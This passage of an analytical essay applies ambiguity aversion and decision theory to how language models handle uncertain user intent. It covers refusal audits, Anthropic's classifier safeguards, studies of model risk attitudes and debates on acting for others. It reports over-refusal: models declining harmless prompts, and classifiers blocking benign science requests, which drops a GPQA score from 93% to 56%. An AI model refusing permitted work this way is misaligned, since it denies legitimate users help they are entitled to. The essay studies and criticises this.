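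The study's original version also reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused ambiguous prompts one after another. The pattern disappeared when Gupta repeated the test with a separate session for each prompt. It had come from putting the prompts into one conversation, where earlier refusals may have encouraged later ones. The rate of unwarranted answers was still high in the new test.

These results are consistent with the evidence of over-refusal, because the same model can decline a harmless question that contains an alarming word and guess at the meaning of a vague question that doesn't. A more cautious threshold for refusals would not help with the vague question, since the useful response to missing information is to ask for it. In the running example, a clarifying question that separates benign from harmful requests well has a higher expected value than any immediate response, whether or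 not refusing is penalized. When a request has an 80% chance of being benign and refusing is penalized, asking is worth 7.6 points and answering in full is worth 6.8.

### The model and the filter in front of it

Open models like those in the audit have to refuse requests themselves. For its strongest models, Anthropic adds classifiers, separate systems that screen requests and may block one even if the model itself would have answered it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that in June the company tuned these safeguards conservatively so it could release Fable 5 quickly and safely, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead.

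The model's trained behaviour was much less restrictive. Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, very rarely over-refused prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

Outside testers triggered the classifiers more often, because their tests contain many questions about science and computer security. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another tester, scored the model twice, once using Opus 4.8's replacement answers and once counting every refusal as a failure.

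| Vals AI test | With replacement answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points. An average over all users would also hide this loss, because most people never trigger a biology classifier, while a biologist may trigger it all day. The replacement model makes the loss much smaller. Like the partial answer in the running example, it gives a benign user most of the value without the greatest danger.

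Anthropic has since made the biology classifier more permissive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic spelled out benign uses in detail in the classifier's written rules, consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier on new examples, and then checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. If the new version catches such requests about as well as the old one, most of the earlier blocks added no safety.

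Anthropic moved more slowly in computer security. It wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had chosen "a wider safety margin" because the model was more capable of cyberattacks, so the classifiers would still block some benign uses. They blocked fewer than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Anthropic also tries to reduce the uncertainty itself for users with a legitimate need. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Checking who is asking raises the estimated chance that a request is benign, so the developer can allow more without becoming less averse to ambiguity.

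### What developers say about over-caution

In their general guidance, both Anthropic and OpenAI reject the idea that refusing is automatically safe. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants Claude to behave, says the risks of over-caution are as real as the risks of causing harm. It also says that failing to help usually has downsides, even if it is sometimes justified. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells the assistant not to refuse a request unless the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users requires it.

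To train a model on an ambiguity-averse objective, a developer would have to estimate how much different users lose when the model refuses, and how uncertain that estimate is, because neither principle gives a number such as the −3 in the table above.

Variational preferences allow for both Anthropic's constitution and its decisions on Fable, which seem to conflict because the company knowingly blocked harmless requests. Under these preferences, caution can grow with the stakes, so a model can keep a wide safety margin for cyberattacks and still refuse little elsewhere, provided that the classifier doesn't apply the same caution to requests that merely look similar.

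### How cautious are models in choice tasks?

Refusals don't show directly how a model treats uncertainty, so economists have started to give language models the same gambles they give people. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models on five tasks about risk and repeated each task 100 times. In one task, a model has $10 and may bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet everything. Some models did so every time, and others bet little or nothing.

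Models with higher safety ratings tended to take fewer risks. To test whether safety training was the cause, researchers fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2% to 8%. The effect persisted when the researchers prompted the models to be more willing to take risks.

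This is evidence that training a model to avoid harm can make it cautious about money too. But the models were fine-tuned to imitate good replies, without the reward models or comparisons that developers use in full preference training. The gambles also have known odds, so the result is about risk and doesn't show how the models treat ambiguity. Some of the change may also be a habit of declining, since models fine-tuned on replies such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" could carry that reluctance over to a question about betting.

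Another result from the same study suggests that the caution affects beliefs as well as choices. Ouyang and colleagues asked models to forecast how much companies would invest, based on transcripts of their calls with investors. Light or moderate fine-tuning sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavier fine-tuning made them systematically too low. A forecaster's dislike of risk should not affect how much it expects a company to invest. A developer who wants a model to act cautiously would still want accurate estimates, so that whoever uses them can decide how much caution to add.

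*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested ambiguity aversion in several small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, using a version of Ellsberg's choice. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, the other holds 50 in an unstated mix, and drawing a red ball from either wins the same prize. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. One version of Olmo3 seemed neutral, but it was mostly following the order in which the options appeared. By comparison, 61% of people in Kocher and colleagues' experiment preferred the bag with known contents for an even-chance gain.

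Models that reasoned before answering behaved very differently when the odds were known. Qwen3-4B switched from the sure payment to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment. The same model was nearly neutral to risk but strongly avoided ambiguity. The smooth ambiguity model can describe this combination, but ordinary expected utility can't.

The experiment shows how consistently the models avoid the unknown urn, but it can't show how strongly. A person or model that even slightly prefers a 50% chance to an unknown one will choose the known urn every time. Kocher and colleagues measured strength by varying the known odds. To test a model the same way, one could replace the 25 red balls with 24, 20 or 10 and see when its choice changes. The models may also have learned the usual answer from the many texts that discuss this puzzle.

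Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated how strongly twelve models dislike risk, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model chose between two investments by writing a single letter. The researchers fitted its choices to the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Given a choice between a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, the formula predicts that Qwen would favour the first and Ministral the second. Someone who asks a model to invest for them without specifying how much risk to take therefore gets whichever attitude that model happens to have.

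This universal risk aversion seems to conflict with Tak and colleagues' finding that models were nearly risk-neutral. The two studies used different gambles, but reasoning may also explain part of the difference, because Buchanan and Foster didn't let models reason before giving the letter, and Tak and colleagues found that reasoning moved models towards maximizing expected value. If so, a user could change a model's attitude to risk just by switching reasoning on.

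The models' measured preferences were only partly consistent. All twelve chose an investment with a higher return and lower risk when one was available, and they seldom ranked investments in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But when both options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third investment plainly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other. On an index where 1 means the extra option had no effect, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

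Minimax regret also allows an unwanted option to change a choice, and Stoye treats such reversals as a sign of ambiguity. That explanation is unlikely here, because the menus stated every option's return and risk. The models with the strongest bias towards a position also tended to be most affected by the third option, which suggests that the layout of the question caused the reversals. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position when they estimated β, and note that the instability changes a choice only when two options are nearly equal in value. They also succeeded in fine-tuning a model towards a chosen level of risk aversion, so these default attitudes can be changed.

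Prompts can shift the results too. When Tak and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to act as a fearful person, it almost never gambled, whatever the expected gain. Some measures of rationality can't distinguish such an attitude from an error. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, scores how closely choices follow expected utility, from random choice to perfect maximization. Helzner tries the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with urns like Ellsberg's, but cautions that the method doesn't test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes the model has a single set of beliefs. A model that consistently avoided unknown odds could appear bad at maximizing.

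It is also unclear whether a model's choices between gambles predict how it responds to requests. In the audit, the Qwen models refused very few harmless prompts, yet Qwen3-4B, a later model from the same family, strongly avoided the unknown urn. To learn how a model responds to doubt about what users want, a developer would have to test it on requests whose chance of being benign is known in some cases and unknown in others.

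## Is it rational to be averse to ambiguity?

Most of the small models that Tak and colleagues tested avoided the urn with unknown contents. A developer who finds this aversion in a model can keep it, strengthen it or train it out, and the choice depends partly on whether the aversion is a mistake. Economists disagree about this. Defenders think admitting ignorance can be more rational than inventing a precise probability. Critics point out that ambiguity-averse agents behave strangely when they receive new information.

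### When nothing supports a single probability

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, imagine an admissions officer, Ann, with two applicants. The first comes from a college she knows well, and about 60% of the similar students she has seen graduated. She knows nothing about the second applicant's college or country, so she uses the programme's overall graduation rate, which is also 60%. A Bayesian represents all uncertainty with one probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. A Bayesian would consider the two applicants equally good bets. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be natural for Ann to prefer a bet on the first.

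The same economists go further in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They imagine a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons, while its experts disagree about how likely this is. If a 90% chance would favour war and a 20% chance would favour peace, the government cannot justify a war by picking 90% just to have a number. In their view, rational beliefs must fit the evidence as well as one another, but Savage's axioms require only that they fit one another. Someone who starts certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom and keep that belief whatever the evidence shows.

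This is a modest defence of ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and colleagues concede that the maxmin rule is also "less than perfectly rational", and think that some decisions have no perfectly rational answer. A maxmin agent must choose a set of distributions, and the ends of its range may be as arbitrary as the 90%.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who introduced multiplier preferences, worry more about using the wrong model. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) describes a decision-maker who distrusts an approximate model and wants a rule that works well across a set of similar ones. Their later paper, *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separates doubt about how much weight each model in a family deserves from doubt about whether any model in the family is right.

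In preference training, the family might contain every reward function that follows the Bradley-Terry formula. More comparisons help a Bayesian choose among these functions. But if the raters' choices depend on something the formula leaves out, the Bayesian will never discover it, because updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero. This is the best argument for some caution beyond expected utility, though it doesn't establish how much caution is justified.

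### A plan that reverses itself

The best-known attack on ambiguity aversion is *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), published in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision. The Ellsberg choices may pass that test when people make them once, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these choices fail it when information arrives partway through the decision.

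Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose a ball is drawn and the agent wins $100 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so and then bets on red or black for the same prize. A plan to bet on black therefore amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", and a plan to bet on red amounts to a bet on "red or yellow".

When a maxmin agent gets new evidence, it usually updates every distribution in its set with Bayes' rule. If the urn holds n black balls, a non-yellow ball is red with probability 30/(30 + n), which ranges from 1/3 to 1.

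| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Worst chance of winning, before the draw | Worst chance of winning, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent plans to bet on black but bets on red after hearing the announcement, which removes yellow as a hedge. Yellow was a hedge for black because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones.

An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can lose money whatever the ball's colour. It would pay a dollar to follow the black plan rather than take a free bet on red or yellow. It then switches to red, so it ends up with that same bet, minus a dollar. An agent that does foresee the switch would pay not to hear the announcement. If dollars measure utility, it would pay up to $33, because a fixed bet on black or yellow has a worst-case expected value of $67, compared with $33 if it hears the announcement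 and switches. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the data.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees that the agent who fails to foresee the switch is irrational, but defends the one who pays to avoid the news. He argues that this agent has nothing against information and only wants to commit itself, and he compares it to a smoker who throws away cigarettes. If the agent could bind itself to bet on black, hearing the announcement would do no harm. More generally, an agent that can commit to any plan can plan to ignore what it learns, so information never makes it worse off.

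Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison with smoking because a craving is physical, whereas people can change how they reason once they see what it leads to. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should study the preferences people still have after reflection, and that some people will still be averse to ambiguity. That is a fair defence of a person with settled preferences, but it is less useful to a developer, who is choosing which preferences to train and has no reason to choose ones that make a model avoid evidence.

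The AI safety researcher Nate Soares discusses a simpler case on the forum LessWrong. A coin has an unknown probability of landing heads, between 40% and 60%. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another costs the same and pays $1.10 on tails. At the least favourable probability, each bet loses 6 cents on average, so a maxmin agent declines either bet alone but accepts the pair, which guarantees a 10-cent profit. An expected utility maximiser would take at least one of the bets, whatever probability it gave to heads.

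A commenter on the post added a fair coin that decides which of the two bets the agent will face. Accepting before the fair coin lands is worth 5 cents, whatever the first coin's chance of heads. Once the agent sees which bet it has, it declines. It would therefore prefer not to see how the fair coin landed, even though the result gives no information about the first coin.

### Would a cautious model ask?

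A language model faces a similar choice when it can ask a clarifying question. In the version of the running example where refusal takes 3 points from a benign user, the model can ask a question whose answer is right 95% of the time and then act on that answer. This plan has a worst case of 0.65 over the full range, which is better than the worst case of any immediate response. A maxmin model therefore plans to ask.

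Suppose the user gives a reassuring reply. A prior that assigned 100% probability to the request being harmful still does after updating, and one that assigned 0% still assigns 0%, so the range is still 0% to 100%. Of the three responses, the partial answer again has the best worst case. The same is true after a worrying reply, so the model gives the partial answer whatever the user says. If the model takes this into account beforehand, it has no reason to ask its question, and it won't ask if doing so would annoy the user even slightly.

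Excluding 0% and 100% from the range hardly helps. With a range of 1% to 99%, the chance that the request is benign could still be as low as 16% after a reassuring reply, so the model still gives the partial answer. Asking does help with a range of 50% to 90%. The model then answers in full after a reassuring reply and in part after a worrying one, which raises its worst case from 3 to 4.75.

Asking some clarifying questions would make a maxmin model strictly worse off. Suppose every answer about cleaning products warns about pool chemicals and has room for one more warning, about either bathrooms or kitchens. One user in three is asking about a bathroom, and the rest are asking about kitchens or pools in unknown proportions. Adding the kitchen warning is certain to help two users in three. If the model first asks whether the question is about a pool, and the user says no, it switches to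 the bathroom warning, just as the agent with the urn switched to red. With that switch, it is certain to help only one in three of all users, so a model that foresees the switch will not ask, even though asking takes no effort.

Asking whether the question is about a bathroom would avoid the problem and give every user the right warning. Aversion to information therefore depends on which questions the model can ask, and a developer who tests only one kind of question could miss it.

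### What the repairs give up

Siniscalchi's title refers to three things a theorist might want: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans the agent will carry out. Expected utility provides the last two. A theory of ambiguity aversion has to give up or restrict at least one of the three.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider require the set of priors to be rectangular, which means that if the agent combines the chance of a piece of news under one prior with the updated beliefs from another, the result is still in the set. The set of priors for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular when the news is that the ball isn't yellow. That news has a one-in-three chance under one prior, and red has a one-in-three chance after the news under another. Al-Najjar and Weinstein calculate that combining the two makes the chance of red one in nine,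 although exactly a third of the balls are red.

The agent could avoid having to change its plan by enlarging its set of priors until the set is rectangular. The larger set includes a prior under which the ball is certainly red, so the bet on black or yellow has a worst case of zero. The agent then prefers red or yellow from the start, but it no longer makes one of Ellsberg's two choices or uses the one thing it knew about the urn, the proportion of red balls. In the cleaning-product example, enlarging the full range in this way allows for every reply to mislead the model, although replies were supposed to be right 95% of the time. Asking and acting on the reply then has a worst case of −5.85, so the model doesn't ask.

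Theorists can instead apply the rule only to news for which the original set is already rectangular, such as whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover ordinary news for which the set isn't rectangular. Hansen notes in *Navigating Uncertainty* that consistent plans are also in tension with admissibility. This is the statistical principle that nobody should use a procedure if another does at least as well in every case and better in some.

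Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let the agent keep its plan by changing how it updates. After the announcement, the agent drops the priors that would make it abandon the plan. In the urn, it drops those with fewer than 15 black balls. Red and black then both have a worst-case chance of one in three, so the agent can still bet on black. The drawback is that its beliefs no longer depend only on the evidence. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, an agent can pay $3 to raise its payoff on yellow from nothing to $10. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black if it has paid and on red if it hasn't. The only difference between the two cases is $3 that it can't get back, since its information and available bets are the same.

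Siniscalchi sees no logical inconsistency here but dislikes the result. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. After learning that the drawn ball isn't yellow, the agent may treat the odds as known or unknown depending on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though ambiguity was supposed to be about the quality of the information.

Commitment is easier to defend in a trained model than in a person. Training can score a policy over whole conversations, so a developer can treat "ask, then act on the reply" as one plan and have the adversary choose the worst prior for it before the conversation starts. The trained model then carries out the plan without recalculating the worst case after each message, so the worst case for asking stays at 0.65.

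Committing in advance also brings maxmin closer to Bayesian choice. If the model can randomise, the best maxmin plan is also a best plan under some single prior in the set. But that prior can change with the options available, and no single prior fits both of the usual preferences in Ellsberg's problem.

Smooth models have the same difficulty. Take the square-root model from earlier, in which the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Before the draw, an agent using this model also prefers to bet on black or yellow. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule raises the weight on "all black" from 50% to 75%, and the agent scores red at 0.68 and black at 0.61. It would keep to its plan only if that weight rose to at least 81%. Hanany and Klibanoff have worked out adjustments of this kind for other models of ambiguity, with the same drawback as before.

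### Putting the stakes into the utilities

A Bayesian would instead keep one prior and be cautious only because some outcomes are bad. For example, fully answering a harmful request might have a value of −40 instead of −6.

| Response | Value if benign | Value if harmful | Expected value at 80% benign | Expected value at 95% benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | −40 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Partial answer | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
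| Refusal | −3 | 1 | −2.2 | −2.8 |

When the chance of a benign request is 80%, an ambiguity-neutral model now gives the partial answer, as it would for any harm worse than −16. It answers in full only if that chance is above 91%, up from 60% when the harm was −6.

Information also has its usual value for the neutral model. The model can ask the 95% reliable question, then answer in full if the reply is reassuring and give the partial answer if it is worrying. This plan is worth 7.4 points, 2.6 more than the 4.8 from the best immediate response. The gain would be only 1 point if the harm were −6, so the model has more reason to ask when the stakes are higher. Free information never lowers the model's expected value, because the model updates a single prior and can always ignore the reply.

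The −40 has to be an honest estimate of the harm. If a developer believes the harm is −6 but enters −40 to make the model careful, the model will stay just as careful after thousands of follow-ups have confirmed the 80%. A developer who enters an honest −40 and then adds a penalty because harmful answers are serious will count the same harm twice.

Some apparent ambiguity aversion also has an ordinary Bayesian explanation. So8res thinks much of it comes from suspicion of whoever offers the bet and from dislike of risk and losses. He regards ambiguity aversion in people as a bias, but accepts that a rational agent could have it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein similarly suggest that people carry over habits from situations in which an opponent can change the odds. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of people who correctly combined the odds of two-stage lotteries were indifferent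 to ambiguity, while 95% of those who didn't were averse to it.

Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many people in so many experiments are simply misapplying a habit. Halevy's striking result shows only that the two tendencies go together, not whether someone who understands the odds perfectly should be neutral to ambiguity.

### What is left of the case for aversion

When the harm is −40, a maxmin model with a range of 50% to 90% and a neutral model with an estimate of 80% both give the partial answer. When a request is more likely to be benign than harmful, the models differ only if the estimate is above 91% and the range extends below 91%. For example, if the estimate is 95% and the range is 85% to 99%, the neutral model answers in full and the maxmin model answers in part. Counting the stakes properly therefore removes much of the practical disagreement, though some reasons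 for extra caution remain.

Users can manipulate what the model sees. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is rational when an opponent knows more or can influence the odds, but think it should depend on the opponent's incentives. A developer could follow this advice by lowering the estimated chance that a request is benign when an attacker could easily copy its wording. The model would then not need a general aversion to unknown odds, and could be less cautious when the user would gain nothing from deception.

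Repetition can also give a reason for caution. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention work by Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp showing that even a Bayesian may make Ellsberg's choices if several balls come from the same urn, because an unfavourable mix affects every draw. Similarly, a language model may use one estimate for many similar requests. Suppose it answers 100 requests in full, scoring 10 points for each harmless request and −6 for each harmful one. If 80% is a well-established frequency of harmless requests and the requests are independent, the expected total is about 680 points, with a standard deviation of 64. If the true share is instead either 50% or 90%, with weights of one quarter and three quarters, the expected total is still 680, but the standard deviation is about 280. A developer who dislikes large swings in the total has an ordinary reason to be more careful in the second case,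 and can include that dislike in the utility assigned to the total.

Neither adjustment removes Hansen and Sargent's doubt. A developer can't assign a sensible probability to a kind of error nobody has thought of, and a reward model may have the wrong form altogether. Some ambiguity aversion is defensible as protection against such errors, as long as the developer applies it to the whole plan and checks that the model still asks useful questions. Ambiguity aversion is much harder to defend as a mere preference for known odds.

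Gilboa and colleagues' point about justification also still holds. In one of their examples, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns without knowing the chance of death with or without it. Some babies will probably die either way, and "I assumed a probability" is a poor explanation for their parents. An agent that acts for other people may need to decide by a standard that those people can accept.

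## Whose attitude should the model adopt?

A health official deciding about a vaccine chooses for babies who cannot say what risks they would accept. A language model also acts for other people, and several groups have some claim to decide how cautious it should be.

| Whose attitude | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The answer is for them, and they usually bear most of the consequences | They may be reckless with other people's safety |
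| The raters | Theirs are the preferences that the developer has actually recorded | They are hired to compare answers and do not live with the results |
| The developer | It controls the training and has to answer for what the model does | It has an interest in avoiding blame |
| People affected by the answer | They may suffer harm without having agreed to any risk | The developer can rarely ask them, and they may also lose out when the model withholds help |
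| Society | Public rules bind every developer and give everyone a say | One rule imposes a single attitude where people reasonably differ |
| Nobody (neutrality) | It gives the best average result if the probabilities are right | The probabilities may be wrong for everyone at once |

### A proxy or a tool?

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask what attitude to risk should guide an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. They describe two models.

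A proxy represents its user and should copy the user's attitude. If a user would rather book a mediocre restaurant than queue for a better one that may be full, an assistant making plans for them should do the same. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and the developer fixes its attitude or offers a few versions. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to retirement funds. In an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14% along the way, and to $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%. Customers choose between such portfolios, but the experts who design them leave out extremes such as holding only stocks.

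The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble has a slightly smaller expected loss, but a cautious patient might refuse it. If a doctor takes the gamble on the patient's behalf and it turns out well, a patient whose caution was only a strategy for living longer has everything they wanted, but the doctor has deprived a patient who also cared about not being exposed to such gambles of something. A proxy makes most sense for people of the second sort, and philosophers disagree about which description fits attitudes to risk in general.

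Clatterbuck and colleagues mention ambiguity aversion but set it aside, so their argument concerns known probabilities. The argument carries over fairly easily when the unknown odds are about the world. Suppose a user wants help choosing between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that few people have tried. If the user dislikes unknown odds, a model acting as their proxy should give weight to that dislike, because the body and the decision are the user's.

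The proxy model fits much less well when the doubt is about the user. Somebody who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas already knows why they are asking. Only the model faces the ambiguity, so the user has no attitude towards it for the model to copy. Users want the full answer whether their purpose is benign or harmful. They may still have views on how a model should handle its doubts about them, for example by asking instead of guessing. But if the purpose is harmful, somebody else is likely to suffer, and the user's willingness to take risks doesn't entitle the model to endanger that person.

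### What developers owe to users and others

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven degrees of developer control, from fully copying each user's attitude to giving everyone the same fixed attitude. In between, a developer might copy users' attitudes within limits, let users choose from a menu of attitudes, or make the system more cautious when the stakes are high. They think developers share responsibility for what their systems do and so should keep some control.

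That responsibility includes a duty of care, which means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer who releases a system without finding out how it behaves is negligent, and one who knows the danger and does too little about it is reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore want developers to test systems with different attitudes to risk and publish the results. For a travel assistant, the results could include how many flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports. Users who choose a version knowing these results take on some of the responsibility.

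Asking for the user's approval does not always have this effect. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged only the supervisor. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers of AI agents could similarly protect themselves by asking users to approve plans at the last moment.

Under ambiguity, the track record is missing. A developer can count missed flights but will seldom learn whether an answer about toxic gas led to an injury. Negligence then becomes the greater concern, because the developer can often reduce the ambiguity by following up a sample of requests or consulting the people at risk, and a cautious setting is a poor substitute for doing so.

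Developers also have duties to people who never use the system. Copying a cautious user's attitude may not protect these people. For example, a self-driving car might drive far above the speed limit because its passenger is terrified of being late. And when a few companies set the attitude of systems that millions of people use, they take over decisions that those people used to make separately. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that such decisions would have little democratic oversight.

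### Should the default be cautious?

A developer usually does not know how much risk a particular user would accept. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues for caution when deciding for such a person. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would mildly relieve a pulled muscle. People might reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for somebody whose attitude to risk they do not know. Her general rule is to follow the person's own attitude if it is known, and otherwise to adopt the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable.

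Buchak bases the rule on what the person affected could later demand an explanation for. The decision-maker owes a justification whenever another choice would have turned out better, and it must be stronger the worse off the person ends up. The possibility that the injury was a spasm is a poor excuse for causing intense pain. But someone who missed out on relief is owed an explanation too, so Buchak rejects judging by the worst outcome alone. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, she would apply heat. Her view resembles minimax regret, but it gives more weight to people who end up badly off.

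Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that losses should count for so much more than missed gains. A client whose adviser invests too cautiously loses the chance of a larger pension and has grounds to complain. They say that Buchak doesn't justify the asymmetry. This overlooks the argument above, but their example does show that a cautious default can harm people. They conclude that the default depends on the developer's attitude to risk. That attitude is a weak basis for choosing a default, because it may reflect which mistakes are likely to lead to lawsuits. As they note, the law compensates people more readily for losses than for missed opportunities.

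Thoma's survey describes other disagreements. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for people than they would for themselves, even when their wishes are known, because the decision-maker feels responsible for the result. Hecht defends choosing less cautiously than some vulnerable people would for themselves, if a gamble offers them a chance of a minimally decent life. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, disputes that respecting other people's attitudes requires caution in decisions that mainly affect future generations.

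Buchak also uses the rule to argue that society should give extra weight to its worse-off members. Nebel, in *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, objects that this leads to choices that go against everyone's rational preferences. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people who set the terms of a society should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone in it. Both objections are about weighing people against one another, so they mostly don't affect the advice about the injured acquaintance.

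People do not consistently follow Buchak's rule. A meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma's survey reports, found that people choose more cautiously for others than for themselves in some contexts and less cautiously in others. Their choices for other people also had little to do with what they predicted those people would choose. These findings concern risk and may not hold when the odds are unknown.

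Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, extends Buchak's rule to unknown odds. He treats ambiguity aversion as a form of risk aversion that can be reasonable. If he is right, someone choosing for a stranger should also lean towards options with known odds. But the extension depends on the claim that ambiguity aversion is reasonable, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein dispute.

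A more specific difficulty for preference ambiguity is that Buchak limits her rule to uncertainty about how much risk someone will accept, and thinks it has no counterpart for uncertainty about what they like. If somebody is buying ice cream for an acquaintance and does not know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, neither flavour is the cautious choice, so it is reasonable to go by what most people prefer. With the injured shoulder, by contrast, a majority in favour of heat would not be enough to justify choosing it if a sizeable minority would refuse the risk.

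Much of what preference data leave unknown is like the choice of ice cream. Suppose some users like long answers, others like short ones, and either group loses 3 points when the model guesses wrong. Both styles have the same worst case, so ambiguity aversion gives no reason to choose one over the other. The request about cleaning products is closer to the injured shoulder, because answering a harmful request in full is a worse mistake than giving a benign user too little detail. Buchak's argument supports a cautious default only when one mistake is worse than the other, as it is here. It does not automatically support refusal, which can harm a benign user.

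### One user or all of them?

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) shows that a user and a developer can see the same choice differently even when they agree about every value and probability. She uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom a system acts for. In her example, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once in a career may reasonably prefer the certain rescue.

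A designer whose software will face the choice 100 times compares saving 100 people for certain with a riskier policy that saves 150 on average. If the cases are independent, the riskier policy has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100 people. Thoma concludes that systems acting for their designers or regulators should be neutral towards risk in each case.

The number of cases needed depends on how much better the riskier option is. Thoma also considers a version in which the riskier option succeeds only 34% of the time. Over 100 cases, it then saves 102 people on average, but has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100, or one per case. Bringing the chance of falling below one per case under 1% would take about 27,000 independent cases. A widely used language model can easily face that many similar requests, but a rescue centre probably cannot.

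Thoma finds serious problems with both perspectives. A system that copies individual caution will almost certainly do worse overall. A neutral one will sometimes save nobody when it could have been certain to save someone, and it gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. She also questions whether users and developers can simply share responsibility, an idea Clatterbuck and colleagues rely on. It seems unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases, or to blame designers for poor overall results that come from copying users' caution.

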